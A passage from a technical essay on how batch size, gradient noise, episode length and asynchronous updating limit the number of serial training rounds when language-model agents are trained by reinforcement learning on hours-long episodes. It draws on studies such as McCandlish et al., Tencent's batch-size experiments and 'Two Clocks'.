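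The bottom of the table is too optimistic because larger batches have to wait longer for their slowest episodes. If episode durations followed an exponential distribution, going from 8,000 to 32,000 episodes per batch would reduce the number of updates by 15% but lengthen each round by about 14%, so total time would fall by less than 3%. The run would be fastest with a batch size of about 19,000.

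### How well the formula predicts real runs

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classification, language modelling, seven Atari games and the strategy game Dota 2. For most tasks, they trained at a range of batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each size, and counted the updates needed to reach a given performance. The formula fitted the results well in most cases. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, across critical sizes ranging from 20 for a small image model to millions for Dota.

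The Atari results are the most relevant of these, because the policy learned from its own play and the data changed as it improved. The results were noisy but generally fit the curve, though some games deviated from it at very small batch sizes. Training full five-a-side Dota at many batch sizes would have taken too much compute, so the paper reports only the measured noise scale, at least 10 million, and the batch size in use. These figures count single observations, and one game contains thousands, so it is hard to infer from them how many whole episodes a batch should hold.

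*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the agent that beat the world champions, includes a batch-size experiment on a game that could take up to two hours to play. Raising the batch from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps cut the number of updates needed early in training by a factor of about 2.5. If the formula holds, the critical batch size was around 270,000 time steps, far below the 10 million above. OpenAI didn't retune the learning rate for each batch size, so the result probably understates the benefit, and the speedup seemed to grow as the agent improved. The trainer learned from segments of about half a minute of play, so updates did not have to wait for games to end.

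McCandlish and colleagues would expect the noise scale to rise during training, because the true gradient shrinks as a policy approaches the best it can do, while the noise stays about the same. In their experiments, the critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more over a run. A developer can therefore start with smaller batches and enlarge them later. In synchronous training with long episodes, this saves computing power early on but very little time, because a round with fewer episodes still lasts as long as an episode.

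*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the noise scale is a reliable guide. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The simple version of the noise scale also assumes equal curvature in every direction, which is unrealistic for a large network.

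Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly, defining it as the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. They took checkpoints saved during the pre-training of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each checkpoint for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly as pre-training progressed and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

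Aach and colleagues later found a smaller discrepancy. Across 433 training runs, the noise scale tracked the critical batch size but underestimated it for models that generate text or images and overestimated it for image classifiers. They attribute part of the disagreement to how the critical batch size is defined. Merrill and colleagues looked for the largest batch from which the loss recovers, whereas McCandlish and colleagues used the batch size at which half the efficiency is lost. Aach and colleagues allowed only a 20% drop in efficiency, but the noise scale erred in the same directions when they varied this threshold.

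Neither study trained with reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that the noise scale is a less reliable shortcut for finding B_crit, but a developer can still find B_crit by fitting K(B) to runs at different batch sizes. With long episodes, relying on the shortcut could make training take much longer. In the worked example, a noise scale ten times too low would lead the developer to use batches of 200 episodes, and the run would need 2,200 updates, or 733 days. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language models trained by reinforcement learning, and its experiments also show a limit to useful batch sizes.

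### Noisier gradients from longer episodes

McCandlish and colleagues expected tasks with long horizons or rare rewards to have a larger noise scale. There is good reason to expect this with GRPO, which applies one end-of-episode score to every action. If an agent took 2,000 actions and three of them decided the outcome, the other 1,997 get the same credit or blame as those three. These errors average out over many episodes, but episodes with more actions have more errors to average out.

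He, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VL Norm* how the variance of an episode's gradient grows with the episode's length. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token the policy wrote, so if the terms are roughly uncorrelated and each has variance V, the gradient from an episode of n tokens has a variance of about V × n. To check this, they had a 7-billion-parameter model answer one mathematics question 128 times and compared each answer's gradient with the average. In the weights they examined, the squared deviation grew in proportion to the length of the answer.

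The original version of GRPO divides each episode's gradient by its length. This shrinks the signal along with the noise, so if all episodes become ten times longer, the signal-to-noise ratio is no better than without the division. If the noise scale grows in proportion to episode length, going from 10,000 to one million tokens would multiply it by 100. That is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that the true gradient stays the same. Longer tasks may contain more decisions worth improving, which would strengthen the signal and offset some of the noise.

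Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied the effect of horizon on its own. Their policy labelled handwritten digits, one per time step, and received an immediate reward for each correct label. The researchers then made the algorithm credit each reward to earlier actions as well, over a horizon h of up to 256 steps. An earlier label cannot affect whether a later one is correct, so the extra credit was pure noise. In theory the variance of the gradient is approximately

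Σ + Π (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π is the noise from misplaced credit. For long horizons this is close to a constant plus a term proportional to h. The number of labelled digits needed to reach 99% accuracy followed that pattern fairly closely, except at short horizons and with larger models.

Hilton and colleagues point out that increasing the batch size by the same factor as the variance exactly compensates for the increase in variance. In the K(B) formula, B_crit rises and K_min stays the same. The policy needs more episodes, but they can run in parallel, so longer horizons require more computing power but no extra rounds.

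This effect depends on the number of actions, so longer episodes add to it only if the agent spends the extra time acting. An agent that waits seven hours for an experiment and writes for one may produce gradients no noisier than those of a coding agent that works for an hour. If both need the same number of updates, the floor K_min × t is still eight times higher for the first agent.

### Whether longer episodes need more updates

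A rise in K_min would be worse than a rise in B_crit. The table below changes one invented constant at a time and again assumes eight-hour episodes.

| Constants | Updates with 2,000 episodes each | Updates with 20,000 episodes each | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_min = 200, B_crit = 2,000 | 400 | 220 | 67 days |
| K_min = 200, B_crit = 20,000 | 2,200 | 400 | 67 days |
| K_min = 400, B_crit = 2,000 | 800 | 440 | 133 days |

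Larger batches make up for a higher B_crit, at a price. Nothing makes up for a higher K_min except shorter episodes or better algorithms.

The digit experiment cannot show whether K_min rises, because the policy had nothing to explore. Every digit appeared regardless of what the policy had done. In a long software task, by contrast, an agent that can't get the program to compile never sees the problems that come afterwards.

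In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) analysed a setting close to synchronous training, in which a learner collects a large batch with a fixed policy before switching to a new one. They proved that for some tasks, the number of these rounds must grow almost in proportion to the number of steps in an episode. Larger batches barely help, because the distance the learner can explore in one round grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. To avoid this limit, the batch size would have to grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

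For example, suppose a task has ten stages, the policy passes each one only a tenth of the time, and the grader gives credit for every stage passed. A batch of 10,000 episodes will contain about one that passes four stages, and a batch a hundred times as large will contain about one that passes six. The policy therefore has to learn the early stages before it can collect useful data on the later ones.

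This is a worst case, and a language model that already has some skill may be far from it. If it passes each stage 90% of the time, 35% of episodes complete all ten, and the first batch contains plenty of data on every stage. Developers also have to choose tasks on which the policy sometimes succeeds, since GRPO gives no training signal when every score in a group is equal. Huang and colleagues note that the limit can disappear if episodes start from a wide enough range of situations. A developer could get some of this benefit by starting episodes from saved points partway through a task, which would also make the episodes shorter.

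Longer episodes might also require smaller steps. The trainer estimates how good a changed policy would be using episodes from the old policy, and the estimate is reliable only while the two policies behave similarly. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced an explicit limit on how far one update may move the policy, and GRPO's restriction on the importance ratio serves a similar purpose. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, but the two policies must still behave similarly because all the episodes come from the old one.

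*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the classical bound on the error of the estimate grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 4,096 tokens, and a divergence between the old and new policies of at most 0.0001 at each token, the bound is 1,677 when the highest possible reward is 1. The paper's tighter bounds reduce this to 35 under the same assumptions, or to 8.2 if the total divergence over the whole response is also at most 0.01. Because the reward cannot exceed 1, even a bound of 8.2 guarantees nothing. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related bound that also depends on the length of the episode.

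For small steps, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the step size. To keep the classical bound constant, an episode with ten times as many tokens would need steps a tenth as large, and therefore perhaps ten times as many updates. In practice, the limits are much less restrictive. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses a looser limit because the theoretical steps would be very small, and developers already train successfully on responses of more than 10,000 tokens. Qwen3 trained on reasoning problems for 170 steps, which suggests that long responses do not always require many updates, though the model was already quite skilled when this training began.

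These results leave K_min uncertain for hours-long episodes. K_min is more likely to rise when the policy still has to discover the later parts of a task than when it can already finish the task sometimes.

### Gwern's argument from large batches

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that serial time need not be much of an obstacle, even for very capable systems. More complicated collections of tasks have a larger noise scale, so training on them can use larger batches, and developers can run as many copies of a model in parallel as their hardware allows. Very large batches also allow large steps, so training can converge in relatively few updates.

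Gwern cites *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), which trained an image classifier in two ways. The standard method used small batches and took 117,000 steps. The alternative used the whole training set for every step and took 3,000 steps. Gwern reasoned that with almost unlimited computing power, the second method could cut training time by a factor of 39.

That saving also depended on other changes to training. On an enlarged version of the dataset, the small-batch method reached 95.2% accuracy, while 3,000 ordinary full-batch steps reached 88.4%. Full-batch accuracy rose to 95.1% after the researchers limited the size of the gradients and added a penalty term to the loss.

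The bigger difficulty in applying the result to reinforcement learning is that the training data change with the policy, so each new gradient has to wait for new episodes. A classifier's training images stay the same, so the trainer can compute the next gradient immediately after each step, and more chips make that calculation faster. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in methods that learn to predict future rewards, where a low error on old data does not ensure a low error on the data that the new policy will produce. Making more updates from each piece of data reduced the amount of data needed, but the fitted curves level off at a minimum above zero.

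Gwern is probably right that hard tasks leave plenty of room for parallel episodes, and the research on gradient noise supports this. But the remaining serial steps may still be slow. Gwern acknowledges that individual copies must not run too slowly, and points to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself at perhaps 0.05 seconds a turn. At that speed, a 200-turn game lasts ten seconds, and 3,000 rounds would take a little over eight hours. With eight-hour episodes, 3,000 rounds would take 1,000 days.

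## Batch-size experiments with language models

The formula K(B) has two unknowns, the critical batch size and the minimum number of updates. Two studies from the second half of 2026 varied the batch size for language models and counted how many updates and episodes each run needed. In both, an episode is a single written answer, usually to a mathematics problem. At 50 tokens a second, the longest answer allowed would take roughly five minutes to write in one study (about 16,000 tokens) and one minute in the other (3,072 tokens). No comparable study exists for episodes that last hours.

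### The square-root rule

The policy benefits fully from a larger batch only if the developer also raises the learning rate. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. Suppose the gradient is mostly noise. A batch four times as large halves the noise, and a step of the same length then makes about twice as much progress in the right direction. The more accurate gradient also allows a step twice as long. Together these give four times the progress per update, so the run needs a quarter as many updates and the same total number of episodes. The general rule is

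learning rate = η₀ × √(B / B₀)

where η₀ is a learning rate that works well at a reference batch size B₀.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of setting the learning rate for a 7-billion-parameter model when the batch grew from 1,024 to 8,192 episodes per update. The square-root rule worked best. Keeping the learning rate constant made training slower, and raising it in proportion to the batch size made training unstable.

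The rule has to fail once a batch has averaged out most of the noise.

### How far the rule holds

Li and colleagues, of Tencent's Hunyuan team, looked for the point at which increasing the batch size fails. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters, about 3 billion used per token) on 4,853 mathematics problems, after removing those the model always or never solved. Each batch contained eight attempts at each of 64 to 4,096 prompts, or 512 to 32,768 episodes, and was used for one optimizer step. The learning rate was one millionth at 128 prompts and scaled with the square root of the batch size.

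The runs with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts learned about equally well from the same number of episodes. The Tencent team calls this batch-size invariance: a developer can double the batch, halve the number of updates and get about the same performance. The runs with batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts learned less from the same number of episodes.

The gradients changed in the same range. If a gradient is mostly noise, doubling the batch should shrink it by about 29%. The measured gradients shrank by nearly that much with each doubling up to 1,024 prompts, but by only 18% from 2,048 to 4,096.

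The table shows what each run needed to reach about 77% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The last column is an extrapolation to synchronous training with eight-hour episodes and enough chips to run the whole batch at once.

| Prompts per update | Updates | Total episodes | Measured time | Time at eight hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 hours | 67 days |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 hours | 40 days |
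| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 hours | 20 days |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 hours | 10 days |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 hours | 5 days |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 hours | 4 days |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 hours | 2 days |
| 256, learning rate not retuned | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 hours | 33 days |

The counts are coarse because the researchers tested each model only at intervals. In the last row, they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts and kept the old learning rate. That run needed 67% more episodes than the run with a retuned learning rate and took 42% longer than the run with 128 prompts. A developer who tried larger batches this way could easily conclude that they don't help.

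The team also tested whether learning depends on the number of prompts in a batch or the total number of episodes. Runs with 128 prompts and eight attempts at each learned much like runs with 64 prompts and sixteen attempts at each. Both had 1,024 episodes per batch, so the total seems to be what matters, at least over that narrow range.

A second set of runs used PPO, an older method that trains a separate model to estimate the expected score. An internal Tencent model was trained on 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Invariance held from 256 to 2,048 episodes per update but failed at 4,096. In the GRPO runs it still held at 8,192, so the limit in one setup does not reliably predict the limit in another.

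### When a larger batch saves time

The time a run takes is the number of episodes it needs, N, divided by its throughput, q, the number of episodes it generates and learns from per hour. A larger batch (2) therefore beats a smaller one (1) only if

q₂ / q₁ > N₂ / N₁

The Tencent team kept the hardware fixed, so throughput could rise only by sharing each read of the weights among more episodes. In the PPO runs, collecting four times as many episodes took 68 seconds instead of 39, so the number collected per second rose by a factor of 2.29. Training throughput did not rise in the same way. Doubling the GRPO batch from 128 to 256 prompts roughly doubled the time to compute an update, from 101 to 209 seconds.

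Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 prompts raised overall throughput by 41% and required no extra episodes, which cut the time to target by 29%. Compared with 128 prompts, a batch of 4,096 raised throughput by 36% but needed 60% more episodes, so reaching the target took 18% longer.

The same rule gives a different result when episodes are long and the developer can add chips. If every round lasts eight hours at any batch size, throughput rises in proportion to the batch, so a larger batch saves time whenever it reduces the number of updates. A batch of 4,096 prompts has four times the throughput of a batch of 1,024 and needs 1.6 times as many episodes, so the run finishes in six rounds instead of fifteen.

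The breakdown at 2,048 prompts matters most to a developer who is short of computing power. A developer who is short of time could keep increasing the batch size, because the number of updates needed to reach the target was still falling at the largest batch tested. Li and colleagues define the critical batch size as the smallest batch that makes at least half as much progress per update as the best one tested. By their figures, that is 2,048 prompts, or 16,384 episodes, though testing even larger batches might have given a higher value. The experiment also shows that K_min for this target cannot be much above six, but it sets no lower limit.

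A new agent would probably need many more than six updates. The model could already solve every training problem some of the time, and the system favoured problems with a success rate near 50%, which are the most likely to give GRPO both successes and failures. Training was also asynchronous, so the update counts might differ somewhat in a synchronous run.

### Several optimizer steps per batch

Many developers take several optimizer steps on each batch, as DeepSeek did. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested whether batch-size invariance still holds with several steps per batch. They trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on batches of 512 to 8,192 episodes, mostly with eight optimizer steps per batch. Each run used 98,304 episodes in total.

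Their theory starts from the square-root rule. With a batch four times as large, the policy takes a quarter as many steps, and each step moves it four times as far along the true gradient. The total distance is the same. However, the harm from overshooting grows with the square of the step. One step of four units therefore loses sixteen times as much as a step of one unit, while four separate steps of one unit lose only four times as much in total. If b is the number of episodes per optimizer step, the progress per episode is

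r(b) = r₀ − C × b

where r₀ does not depend on the batch size and C grows with the curvature and with the square of the learning rate. For moderate batches, the number of episodes needed to reach a target is then about

N(B) = N_min × (1 + B / B*)

where B is the number of episodes per round and B* is the critical batch size. This has the same form as the episode count that follows from K(B), but here B* depends on the learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues assumed that the developer finds the best learning rate separately for every batch size. The square-root rule instead assigns one, and if the starting value is high, the steps at large batch sizes become too long.

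The experiments gave mostly consistent results. Models trained on batches of 1,536 episodes learned almost as efficiently as those trained on batches of 512, but larger batches needed more and more episodes to make the same progress. The next table compares how many episodes were needed to reach 15% accuracy on held-out problems with batches of 4,096 and 512.

| Learning rate at 512 episodes | Extra episodes needed at 4,096 | Implied critical batch size | Reduction in rounds |
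|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 40% | about 9,300 | 5.7 times |
| 0.000005 | 72% | about 4,000 | 4.7 times |
| 0.00001 | 134% | about 1,900 | 3.4 times |

Even in the last row, the larger batch takes less than a third as many rounds, so it would still be much faster with eight-hour episodes and enough chips.

The larger batch helped less when the researchers repeated the comparison on a general-purpose model of the same size. The smaller batch reached 8% accuracy after about 14,000 episodes, which took 27 rounds. The larger batch needed 6.2 times as many episodes, about 86,000, and took 21 rounds. Running eight times as many episodes per round therefore saved only six rounds. The comparison rests on one run of each kind, but it suggests that some models reach the limit of useful batch sizes early.

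Taking eight optimizer steps per batch instead of one made the mathematics model more accurate at the lowest learning rate, but not at a rate five times as high. After 98,304 episodes in batches of 4,096, the model trained at the lowest rate reached 24.0% accuracy with eight steps per batch and 17.1% with one. At the higher rate, it reached 25.4% with eight steps and 25.5% with one.

### Collapse after a fixed number of episodes

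The second "clock" in the title measures how long a run lasts before it collapses. Li, Quan and colleagues counted a run as failed when its accuracy fell below half of its previous best or its gradients became and stayed abnormally large. They removed GRPO's limit on the importance ratio to see when runs would fail without that protection. Runs with 512 episodes per batch failed after as many as 81 rounds, and runs with 4,096 failed after 7 to 10. At both batch sizes, the failures came after 30,000 to 50,000 episodes.

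Their explanation is that a run fails once the policy has drifted a certain distance in a roughly constant direction. The square-root rule keeps the drift per episode the same at every batch size, so the failure point should be

N_fail = constant × √b / learning rate

Of the 18 unprotected runs that failed, 14 failed within a factor of 1.5 of this prediction. With the limit on the importance ratio restored, small-batch runs lasted about twice as long before failing, and large-batch runs about four times as long. With the limit in place, the runs with 4,096 episodes per batch did not fail within their budget unless the researchers doubled the learning rate.

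The number of episodes before failure is specific to the model and the training recipe. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million outputs, a hundred times more than these runs completed before failing. If failure does depend on the number of episodes, though, a developer using very large batches has few rounds in which to notice a problem. With eight-hour episodes, the unprotected runs would have failed after 27 days at the small batch size and after two to three days at the large one.

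*Two Clocks* recommends starting with small batches, which yield more learning per episode, and switching to large ones before training with small batches becomes unstable. In the tests, 24,576 episodes in batches of 512, followed by batches of 4,096, came close to the best result from any fixed batch size. That schedule saves episodes but takes longer. With eight-hour episodes, its 66 rounds take 22 days, while using batches of 4,096 throughout takes 24 rounds, or eight days.

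### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rates. The eight-step runs in *Two Clocks* used learning rates 4, 20 and 40 times as high as Tencent's, after conversion to the same number of episodes per optimizer step by the square-root rule. If higher learning rates lower the critical batch size, Tencent should see invariance over a wider range, and it did. However, the models differ greatly in size, and a learning rate that is low for one model can be high for another.

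The number of optimizer steps per batch seems to explain only part of why larger batches need more episodes. Li, Quan and colleagues also ran their model with one step per batch, as Tencent did, and the batch of 4,096 still needed about 20–45% more episodes than the batch of 512. The gap was smaller at the higher of the two learning rates, the opposite of what their theory predicts. They tested accuracy only every 8,192 episodes, so a difference of this size may be noise.

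Tencent's results show a similar gap, with the smallest batch reaching the target after 102,400 episodes and batches two to sixteen times as large needing 122,880, or 20% more. Both studies are therefore consistent with a small loss of efficiency at moderate batch sizes and a larger loss at larger sizes. Their results differ mainly in where the larger loss begins.

### More prompts or more attempts

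A developer who can use a larger batch can add either prompts or attempts at the same prompts. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per prompt from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed, and their learning curves hardly changed. A more extreme split did worse in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026). With batches of 256 episodes, accuracy on held-out problems was 1 to 16 percentage points higher for 32 prompts with eight attempts each than for 256 prompts with one attempt each, depending on the model and the data.

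Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range, up to 2,048 attempts per prompt, in experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of attempts rose with the total number of episodes in the run. It levelled off at 512 on problems the model could solve 30–60% of the time, and at a lower number on much harder problems, because many attempts went to problems the model never solved. Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of more attempts partly to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the policy worse at another. Larger groups of attempts spread progress more evenly across problems.

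The Tencent team may have missed some of this benefit because it counted only the episodes left after discarding groups whose episodes all had the same score. Larger groups are less likely to be discarded. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight episodes contain no success, compared with 4% of groups of 64.

For runs with few updates, Cheng and colleagues recommend more prompts and fewer attempts at each, though the pattern was irregular on hard problems. They sought the best use of a fixed number of episodes, so their advice does not account for the extra time that serial updates take.

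Larger batches may also raise the performance a run can reach. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, small batches did better at first for the same computing power, but larger ones later overtook them. The small-batch runs also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on problems like those in training kept rising.

### Experiments with agents

There is much less evidence on agents that work over many turns. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks on websites in at most 30 steps. They compared batch sizes of 32 and 128 at the same learning rate. Performance improved faster early on with the smaller batch, but was about even after ten hours. Tencent's control run suggests that an unchanged learning rate holds the larger batch back, so this comparison probably understates the larger batch's value.

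In *SWE-growth* (2026), which trained software-repair agents, raising the number of attempts per task from four to eight brought only modest gains. *AgentJet* (2026) describes an automated sweep of batch sizes from 1 to 64 for an agent that solves competition mathematics. Batches smaller than 16 did worse, and larger ones did no better within the limit of 60 training steps. Giving the agent more tokens per turn helped more than enlarging the batch. The batches in this sweep were far smaller than those at which Tencent's runs lost efficiency, so gradient noise probably still mattered. The plateau could instead have come from a learning rate that did not suit the larger batches, from the short runs, or from a token limit that held every run back.

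*BankerToolBench* (2026) comes closest to the problem of long episodes. Its agents build the spreadsheets and presentations that junior investment bankers produce, and a second agent grades the files against more than a hundred criteria. Collecting new episodes after every update would have been too slow, so the researchers collected 1,600 episodes once and trained only on those. Collecting them on one server with eight GPUs took about 35 hours for a 4-billion-parameter model and 177 hours for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training on them took less than six hours.

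With the smaller model, they compared several batch sizes. The largest, which used the whole filtered training set for every update, gave the most stable training and the best results on 20 held-out tasks. They suspect that it reduced gradient noise. More than half of the episodes had scored exactly zero, so the useful signal was sparse. But the policy generated no new episodes during training, so the experiment shows the value of averaging within one feedback round, not how many rounds a banking agent would need.

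### Conditions for hours-long episodes

A million-token episode is about 60 times as long as the longest that Tencent allowed and more than 300 times as long as the longest in *Two Clocks*. Larger batches can save as many rounds with million-token episodes as they did in these experiments only if the policy already succeeds often enough. Tencent removed every problem that its model never solved, and a developer who did the same with a new set of day-long tasks might have very few left.

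The gradient must also remain noisy at large batch sizes, which is the most likely of the conditions to hold. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) estimated the true gradient in simulated control tasks from about two million episodes and found that GRPO's noise scale grew with the length of the task. If the same happens with language models, efficient batches for long episodes could be larger than the 8,192 episodes at which Tencent's GRPO runs still showed invariance. But the noise-scale measurements come from one run per setting, in tasks such as making a simulated animal run.

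It is harder to tell whether the policy could still take large steps. The savings depend on replacing many small updates with a few large ones, and *Two Clocks* found that curvature already imposed a penalty for this with answers of at most 3,072 tokens. No one has measured how that penalty changes when each episode contains thousands of actions.

Finally, the developer would have to find a suitable learning rate, because the square-root rule adjusts the rate for a new batch size but not for a new task. Repeating Tencent's sweep with eight-hour synchronous episodes would take 67 days even if all the runs were done in parallel, because the smallest batch needs 200 updates. Leaving out every batch below 512 prompts would shorten the sweep to ten days, but each trial would then need enough chips to run at least 4,096 episodes at once.

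## Updating the model while episodes are still running

Asynchronous training lets the trainer update the policy while some episodes are still running, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest episode in each batch. A 90-day run with eight-hour episodes can then include thousands of updates instead of 270, but it still takes eight hours to see the result of a complete episode with the updated policy.

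### The asynchronous loop

In the talk *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garg and Li, two founders of the training company Applied Compute, show how long the wait for the slowest answers can be. They requested 32 answers to each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99% of the answers arrived within 40 seconds and the last 1% took another 80, so the GPUs spent two thirds of the time working on about 1% of the answers.

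To avoid this, the developer divides the chips into generators and trainers, which work at the same time:

1. The generators keep a fixed number of episodes running. When one ends, they start another from a new prompt.
2. A grader scores the finished episode and puts it in a queue.
3. When the queue holds a full batch, the trainer takes it and computes an update.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators and takes the next batch.

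*MOLT* (2026), a paper on a training framework, explains that a slow tool now delays only the episode that called it or, with GRPO, that episode's group.

The two sides have to work at about the same speed. With too few generators, the queue runs empty and the trainer sits idle. With too many, finished episodes pile up and go stale before the trainer reaches them. Garg and Li therefore look for the split at which

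training GPUs × tokens each can train on per second ≈ generating GPUs × tokens each writes per second

In their simulation, the best split was about 60% faster than synchronous training on the same number of GPUs. *BRACE* (2026) measured a larger gain for an agent that answers questions by searching documents. Asynchronous training cut the time per update from 546 to 219 seconds.

The gain could be larger still for long episodes with very uneven durations. In the earlier example of a synchronous batch of 256 episodes averaging one hour, the slowest takes 6.1 hours. A generator that starts a new episode as soon as one ends could complete about six times as many episodes in that time. The real advantage would be smaller, because the last episodes of a synchronous batch run faster once fewer episodes share the chips.

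### How many updates fit in a run

Let L be the number of updates the trainer makes during one episode. The time between updates is t / L, so a run of length T holds

K = T / (t / L) = L × T / t

With eight-hour episodes and L = 8, the trainer makes one update an hour, or 2,160 in 90 days. (The true count is slightly lower because no episode finishes in the first eight hours.)

The extra updates make the data older. An episode that starts under version 100 of the policy finishes when the trainer has reached about version 108. Its first actions are therefore about L updates old when their score arrives, and any time the episode spends in the queue adds to that.

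The developer sets L by choosing how many episodes run at once, M, and how many go into each update, B. If all episodes take equally long, M of them finish in every period of length t, which is enough for M / B updates. When durations vary, the average episode sets the pace of the updates, and the longest one ages the most:

L for the longest episode = (M / B) × (longest duration / mean duration)

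In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) derive this formula using token counts instead of durations. In their worked example, 44 GPUs each generate 192 answers at once, 8,448 in total, and the longest answer is twice the average length. The oldest tokens are about 132 updates old with 128 answers per update, but only about eight updates old with 2,048, because updates then come less often.

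The table applies the formula to a 90-day run with 8,000 eight-hour episodes running at once. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments behind the formula used answers that took minutes. Every row uses about 2.16 million episodes.

| L | Episodes per update | Time between updates | Updates | Successive feedback rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8 hours | 270 | 270 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2 hours | 1,080 | 270 |
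| 8 | 1,000 | 1 hour | 2,160 | 270 |
| 32 | 250 | 15 minutes | 8,640 | 270 |

The last column stays the same because no result can arrive before its episode ends. Suppose an update at hour 100 changes how the policy plans its work. The first episodes that begin with the new plan finish at hour 108, and until then there is no evidence of whether the plan helped. In the meantime, the trainer makes seven more updates, all from episodes that began with the old plan. If each such change depends on the outcome of the one before, the run can make at most 270 of them. A run with L = 8 resembles eight synchronous runs that start an hour apart and share one set of weights.

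The limit of 270 rounds applies only to the eight-hour episodes. If the same run also contains one-hour tasks, the policy can go through up to 2,160 rounds on them. A synchronous batch would limit the short tasks to 270 rounds as well, because each update would have to wait for the eight-hour episodes to finish.

A developer could also get 2,160 updates from synchronous training by splitting each batch of 8,000 episodes into eight mini-batches. DeepSeek split its batches into sixteen. If every episode took exactly eight hours and training took no time, asynchronous training would be no faster. Piché and colleagues acknowledge that their system gains little when all answers have the same length. With mini-batches, staleness rises from zero to seven updates within each round, while in asynchronous training all batches are about equally stale.

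More frequent updates could shorten a run considerably if the policy learned as much from stale data as from fresh data. With the invented constants used earlier (K_min = 200 and B_crit = 2,000), synchronous batches of 8,000 episodes need 250 rounds, or 83 days. Batches of 1,000 need 600 updates, which take 25 days at one an hour. This is less than the 67-day floor of K_min × t, which assumed one update per round. However, stale data cannot be as good as fresh data at every value of L, because at L = 600 the trainer would make all 600 updates using episodes that began under the original weights.

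### New weights in the middle of an episode

When new weights arrive, a generator can finish its current episodes with the old weights or switch immediately. *DORA* (2026) uses one version of the policy throughout each episode. ServiceNow's PipelineRL switches during the episode. After every update, its generators pause briefly to load the new weights, then continue each unfinished answer from where it stopped.

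If the model is updated while an episode is running, several versions of the policy generate that episode. With eight-hour episodes and hourly updates, the actions from the first hour are about eight updates old when the trainer uses them, and those from the last hour are about one update old. The average age is 4.5 updates, compared with 8 when one version generates the whole episode, but the oldest actions are the same age in both cases.

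Switching policies mid-episode also shortens the wait for feedback on late actions. If an update changes how the policy checks its finished work, episodes already in their last hour can use the change and be scored within the hour. Training can therefore improve late actions sooner than early ones. But these late actions continue work that an older policy began, so their scores may show little about how the new policy would perform after a better start.

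Piché and colleagues tested the method by training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They used 128 H100 GPUs, 48 for generating answers and 80 for training, and made 1,000 updates with 1,024 answers each. The model reached the same average reward about twice as fast as in a comparison run that generated 32 batches at a time and then trained on them one after another. They partly estimated the comparison run's speed from tests on fewer GPUs. Generating 64 batches at a time would have used the hardware better, but training diverged.

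Nearly all of the gain came from producing answers faster. The model learned about as much from each answer as it did in comparison runs with 8 or 16 batches at a time. Some tokens were more than 50,000 answers (about 49 updates) old, but most were much newer.

To check whether changing the weights partway through an answer disrupts it, one team replayed saved versions of the policy and switched between them during answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The mixed answers stayed close to what the newest version would have written, and closer than answers written entirely by an old version. The generators kept the cached results that the old weights had computed for the earlier text, and recomputing them made only a small difference. This helps with long episodes, where recomputing the cache for up to a million tokens after every update would take a lot of computing power, but nobody has repeated the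 test at that length.

According to the paper's list of limitations, learning speed for a developer with abundant hardware depends on "the best possible generation latency" and "the environment feedback delay". Answers in the paper's experiments took at most several minutes, so the delay was small, but with eight-hour episodes it would be the main constraint.

### Limits on how old the data may be

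Very old data can make training unstable, so most systems set a maximum age. A maximum also limits the number of updates. If no action may be more than A updates old when the trainer uses it, the trainer can make only about A updates per episode, and the run holds at most

K = A × T / t

With a stricter limit, the trainer has to wait more or discard more data. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a system with a limit of one update. Its trainer waits when it doesn't have enough recent data and discards anything older. With eight-hour episodes, that limit would bring the run back to 270 updates.

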